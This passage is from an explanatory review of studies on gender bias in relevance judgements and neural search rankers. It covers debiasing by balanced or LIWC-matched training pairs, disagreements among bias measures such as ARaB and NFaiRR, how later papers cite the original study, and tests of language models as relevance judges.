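The researchers then tested whether different training data would narrow the gap. They took 14,000 training queries of each gender and sorted them into bins by their BM25 score with the judged passage. Their first method, query matching, paired randomly drawn male queries with female queries from the same bin until no more pairs were possible. This gave the two groups the same spread of scores but discarded the unpaired queries. Their second method, query generation, kept all the queries. The language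 model DocT5 generated five new queries for each passage in the collection, the 2021 classifier labelled them by gender, and the researchers added some to each bin until it held as many female queries as male ones.

Rankers trained on either balanced set had a significantly smaller gap. Query generation narrowed it more, and overall search quality stayed about the same or improved, perhaps because the new queries made the training data larger and more varied. This goes beyond the 2021 study because the researchers changed the training pairs and found that the gap changed too.

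But they also conclude that the judgements "systematically favor male over female queries", which suggests that the judging was at fault, and they did not show this. If questions about pregnancy share fewer words with their best answers than questions about an actor's age do, the same pattern would appear even with perfect judgements.

### Matching passages by their wording

The second follow-up dealt with the wording directly. Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2023), in *De-biasing Relevance Judgements for Fair Ranking*, added training pairs in which the passages for female and male queries had similar LIWC profiles. They hoped that a ranker trained on such pairs would not learn to associate either gender with, for example, more anxious language. They decided against paying people to judge new pairs, partly because of the cost and partly because the new judges might have the same biases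 as the old ones. Instead they automated the process:

1. They trained T5, a language model that turns one text into another, on MS MARCO's judged pairs until it could write a query that a given passage would answer. They then ran it on the whole collection.
2. They labelled the new queries with the 2021 classifier, which found 298,389 female, 460,776 male and about 8.06 million neutral ones.
3. They used LIWC to give each passage a profile of 22 scores, one for each category reported in the 2021 study.
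4. For each query of one gender, they looked for the query of the other gender whose passage had the most similar profile.
5. They added these matched queries and their passages to MS MARCO's small training set and trained a BERT ranker on the mixture.

The original judgements stayed in the training set, so the method dilutes any bias in them rather than removing it.

The matching in step 4 is fairly loose because it uses cosine similarity, which compares the proportions between categories and ignores the amounts. It multiplies the two passages' scores in each category, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the two profiles' vector lengths. With only two categories, a passage with 2% anxiety words and 1% work words has a similarity of (2 × 1 + 1 × 2) / (√5 × √5), or 0.8, to a passage with 1% and 2%. Its similarity to a passage with 4% and 2% is 1, the maximum, because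 the proportions are the same. A female passage could therefore have twice as many anxiety words as its male match.

Adding more matched pairs gradually made the ranker worse at search. Its MRR@10 was 0.3080 with the original data, 0.3100 with added pairs at a ratio of 5%, 0.3039 at 15%, 0.3002 at 25% and 0.2905 at 35%. Only the drop at 35% was statistically significant, so Bigdeli and colleagues used 25% in their other tests.

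They first ran the 2021 study's gendered queries through the ranker and measured the share of words in the results that fell into each LIWC group. The table gives these shares. Some gaps differ slightly from the differences between the rounded shares.

| LIWC group | Original data: female / male | Gap | With matched pairs: female / male | Gap | Reduction in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 3.15% / 2.90% | 0.25 | 3.04% / 2.88% | 0.16 | 36% |
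| Cognitive processes | 7.25% / 5.21% | 2.04 | 7.30% / 5.63% | 1.67 | 18% |
| Drives | 5.45% / 6.41% | 0.95 | 5.36% / 6.24% | 0.88 | 7% |
| Personal concerns | 6.00% / 8.29% | 2.29 | 5.46% / 7.47% | 2.01 | 12% |

The figures for the original data are useful in their own right because the 2021 study did not report such rates. The passages are a ranker's results rather than judged passages, but the differences are in the directions the earlier study would suggest. A 50-word passage has about one more word related to cognitive processes when retrieved for female queries, and about one more related to personal concerns when retrieved for male queries. The gap in emotions is only one word in 400, but this measure combines positive and negative emotion, so it could hide a larger difference in anxiety or anger.

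The gap in emotions was the smallest, and the matched pairs reduced it by the largest percentage, 36%, which is only nine words in every ten thousand. The gap in cognitive processes shrank by 37 words in ten thousand, mostly because results for male queries gained words of this kind. If the original gap came from the topics of the queries, it is not clear that narrowing it improved the results.

Bigdeli and colleagues also tested the ranker on the 1,765 neutral queries from Rekabsaz and Schedl. TF ARaB, the version based on word frequency, fell by 18%, from 0.072 to 0.059. The difference between male and female references in the same results, measured with LIWC, fell by only 6%. Both measures count gendered words, but one shows three times as large a reduction as the other, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on either.

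The two bias measures disagreed more when the method was compared with AdvBert on BERT-Tiny, a much smaller ranker. AdvBert trains a ranker to hide gender from a second network trained to detect it. On the same neutral queries, TF ARaB fell by 38% with the matched pairs and 16% with AdvBert, but the LIWC measure fell by 11% with the matched pairs and 25% with AdvBert. The matched pairs also lowered BERT-Tiny's MRR@10 from 0.219 to 0.199. That was a smaller loss than AdvBert's, but a 9% drop does not fit well with the paper's claim that the method maintains search quality.

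The experiment also lacks an important control. Bigdeli and colleagues compared training with matched pairs to training with no added pairs, but not to training with the same number of unmatched generated pairs. The improvement might therefore come from the generated queries in general rather than from the balanced wording.

### Can the measures be trusted?

Bigdeli and colleagues call their scores "proxy measures" of bias because nobody had shown them to be reliable. Arabzadeh and Bagheri, who worked on the 2021 study, had already helped to test some of them with Klasnja and colleagues. Their 2022 paper, *On the Characteristics of Ranking-based Gender Bias Measures*, compared the two versions of ARaB with a newer measure, NFaiRR. NFaiRR gives each passage a neutrality score of 1 if it has few gendered words or an equal number for each gender, and 0 if it has more than a few and they all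 refer to one gender. It then adds up the scores, giving more weight to passages near the top of the ranking, and divides the total by the highest total that any reordering of the candidate passages could achieve.

The researchers ran the 1,765 neutral queries through BM25, sorted them by each measure, and divided each list into four equal groups. The groups of most and least biased queries matched fairly well across measures. In the two middle groups, NFaiRR and ARaB had only about half of the queries in common. Random sorting would give an overlap of a quarter, so the measures are related but far from interchangeable.

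Klasnja and colleagues also shortened the measures' list of about 400 gendered words, keeping a random 75%, 50% or 25% of it. The scores moved closer together as the list shrank, which made biased and unbiased queries harder to tell apart. They present this as evidence that even slight changes matter, but their smallest cut, a quarter of the words, was not slight.

In a third test, they checked which LIWC categories rise and fall with each measure. They found that male references correlated most strongly with all three measures, and took this as a sign that the measures may be biased. A simpler explanation is that these passages mention men more often than women. The top five categories for each measure also include references to the past and present and tentative words such as "maybe", but no emotions, drives or personal concerns. A lower ARaB score is therefore weak evidence that a ranker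 has lost the kind of bias the 2021 study reported.

The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Rekabsaz and Schedl used ARaB and found neural rankers more biased than BM25. Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Bias in a Ranked List using Term-based Representations*, applied NFaiRR to the same neutral queries and found BM25 less fair than all ten neural rankers they tested. BM25 scored 0.723 and BERT 0.779, where 1 is the fairest score. The findings can both be true because ARaB allows results that lean toward men to cancel out results that lean toward women, while NFaiRR penalises a lean in either direction. A neural ranker could return fewer gendered passages than BM25 but favour men more consistently in those it returns.

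Abolghasemi and colleagues also object to NFaiRR. If half of the top ten passages are only about women and the other half only about men, NFaiRR gives the list the lowest possible score, although the list as a whole is balanced. Their own measure, TExFAIR, measures balance across the whole list. Its correlation with NFaiRR across queries was at most moderate, ranging from 0.34 to 0.55 depending on the ranker and query set.

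The 2021 team and their co-authors accept much of this criticism. In their book-length survey in the series *Foundations and Trends in Information Retrieval*, Seyedsalehi and colleagues write that researchers have done little to validate the field's measures or to study how to validate them. The usual approach would be to compare the scores with people's ratings, but the raters may be biased too, and it is hard to get them to rate individual documents on a consistent scale. They propose showing people two sets of results for the same query and asking which is more biased. They also warn that a measure that works for neutral queries may need separate validation for gendered ones. In *Measuring Bias in Search Results Through Retrieval List Comparison* (2024), Ratz, Schedl and colleagues, whose group includes both creators of ARaB, likewise describe reliable measures as hard to define.

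Some passages have human labels, but these don't record stereotyping. *Towards Fair Rankings* compared crowd workers' labels with NFaiRR's neutrality score and with language models' answers, using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The neutrality score's agreement with the crowd workers was 0.27 on one dataset and 0.39 on another, while the best language models reached 0.86 and 0.57.

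The crowd workers had to judge whether a passage explicitly refers to one gender more than the other. One example labelled "male" calls Elon Musk a billionaire entrepreneur. Workers were also told to treat words such as "nurse" and "soldier" as neutral. A language model that agrees with these labels is good at recognising which gender a passage is about, but it may be no better than a word count at recognising a stereotype.

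### What other researchers cite the study for

Researchers outside the group cite the study for broader claims than its results support. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) cites it, along with papers by Rekabsaz and Schedl and by Krieg and colleagues, for identifying sources of gender bias, including imbalances in training data and biases in human judgements "that models internalize during training". The 2021 study did not isolate the judges' contribution to the bias or train a ranker.

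Afzali, Velae and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture*, stretch the result further by citing the study, among other sources, for the claim that biases in retrieval systems pose risks in areas such as hiring and health care. Some of the judged passages are about health, but the study did not examine harm to patients or job applicants.

Neither paper uses the study's classifier, gendered queries or LIWC results, so neither depends on the citation. Afzali and colleagues built a ranker that represents each word as a combination of separate "senses", and halved the weight of the two senses most closely tied to gender. They tested it on the neutral queries from Rekabsaz and Schedl. Boolean ARaB for the top ten results fell from 0.047 to 0.042, and MRR@10 from 0.334 to 0.325.

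Chen and colleagues examined the internal computations of five rankers to find out why they score a passage differently when only its gendered words change. They used the *Grep-BiasIR* passages, including a neutral version of each. The difference was already present in the embeddings, the word vectors that enter the network. A few components in the later layers then passed it to the final score. Those components also help match a passage's words to the query's, so suppressing them could make search results worse.

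This could mean that gender bias comes from the language models that rankers are built on rather than from relevance judgements. But the rankers had already received further training for search, which can also change the embeddings. To separate the two sources, researchers would have to run the same analysis before and after that training.

Other papers seem to cite the study but actually cite different work by Bigdeli, who was the lead author of several papers on gender bias in search. One of these, also from 2021, is about rewriting queries to reduce bias. Abolghasemi and colleagues cite that paper and two later ones, and *Towards Fair Rankings* cites only the 2023 paper on matched training pairs. Counting references to "Bigdeli et al." would therefore exaggerate the influence of the ECIR 2021 study.

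The group's own summaries vary in accuracy. In the 2022 paper, Seyedsalehi and colleagues write that the study found biases "towards/against different genders", which could wrongly suggest that the passages favoured one gender overall. The wording in the 2023 paper is more careful, describing collections that "may include systematic psychological biases". The book summarises the individual findings accurately, but the same chapter calls biased training data one of the main sources of gender bias in rankers, "if not the main" one. The 2021 study cannot support that ranking of causes.

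### Language models as judges

Researchers increasingly use language models to make relevance judgements, so it matters whether these models also judge by gender. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance*, tested this while controlling for topic. They paired a real advertisement, such as one for engineering recruitment, with the query "Jobs for female" and then with "Jobs for male". The advertisement's relevance should not change between the two. They also tried "Jobs for women" to see how much wording alone affects the judgement.

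They tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and Qwen-7B, a smaller model they had trained on 700,000 labelled examples. Some of the comparisons fitted common stereotypes, particularly about gender and occupation, so replacing human judges with language models would not guarantee unbiased judgements.

Wang and colleagues changed the gender in the query and kept the advertisement fixed, so their experiment does not test the 2021 result itself. A language model could pass it and still favour anxious answers when a question is about women.
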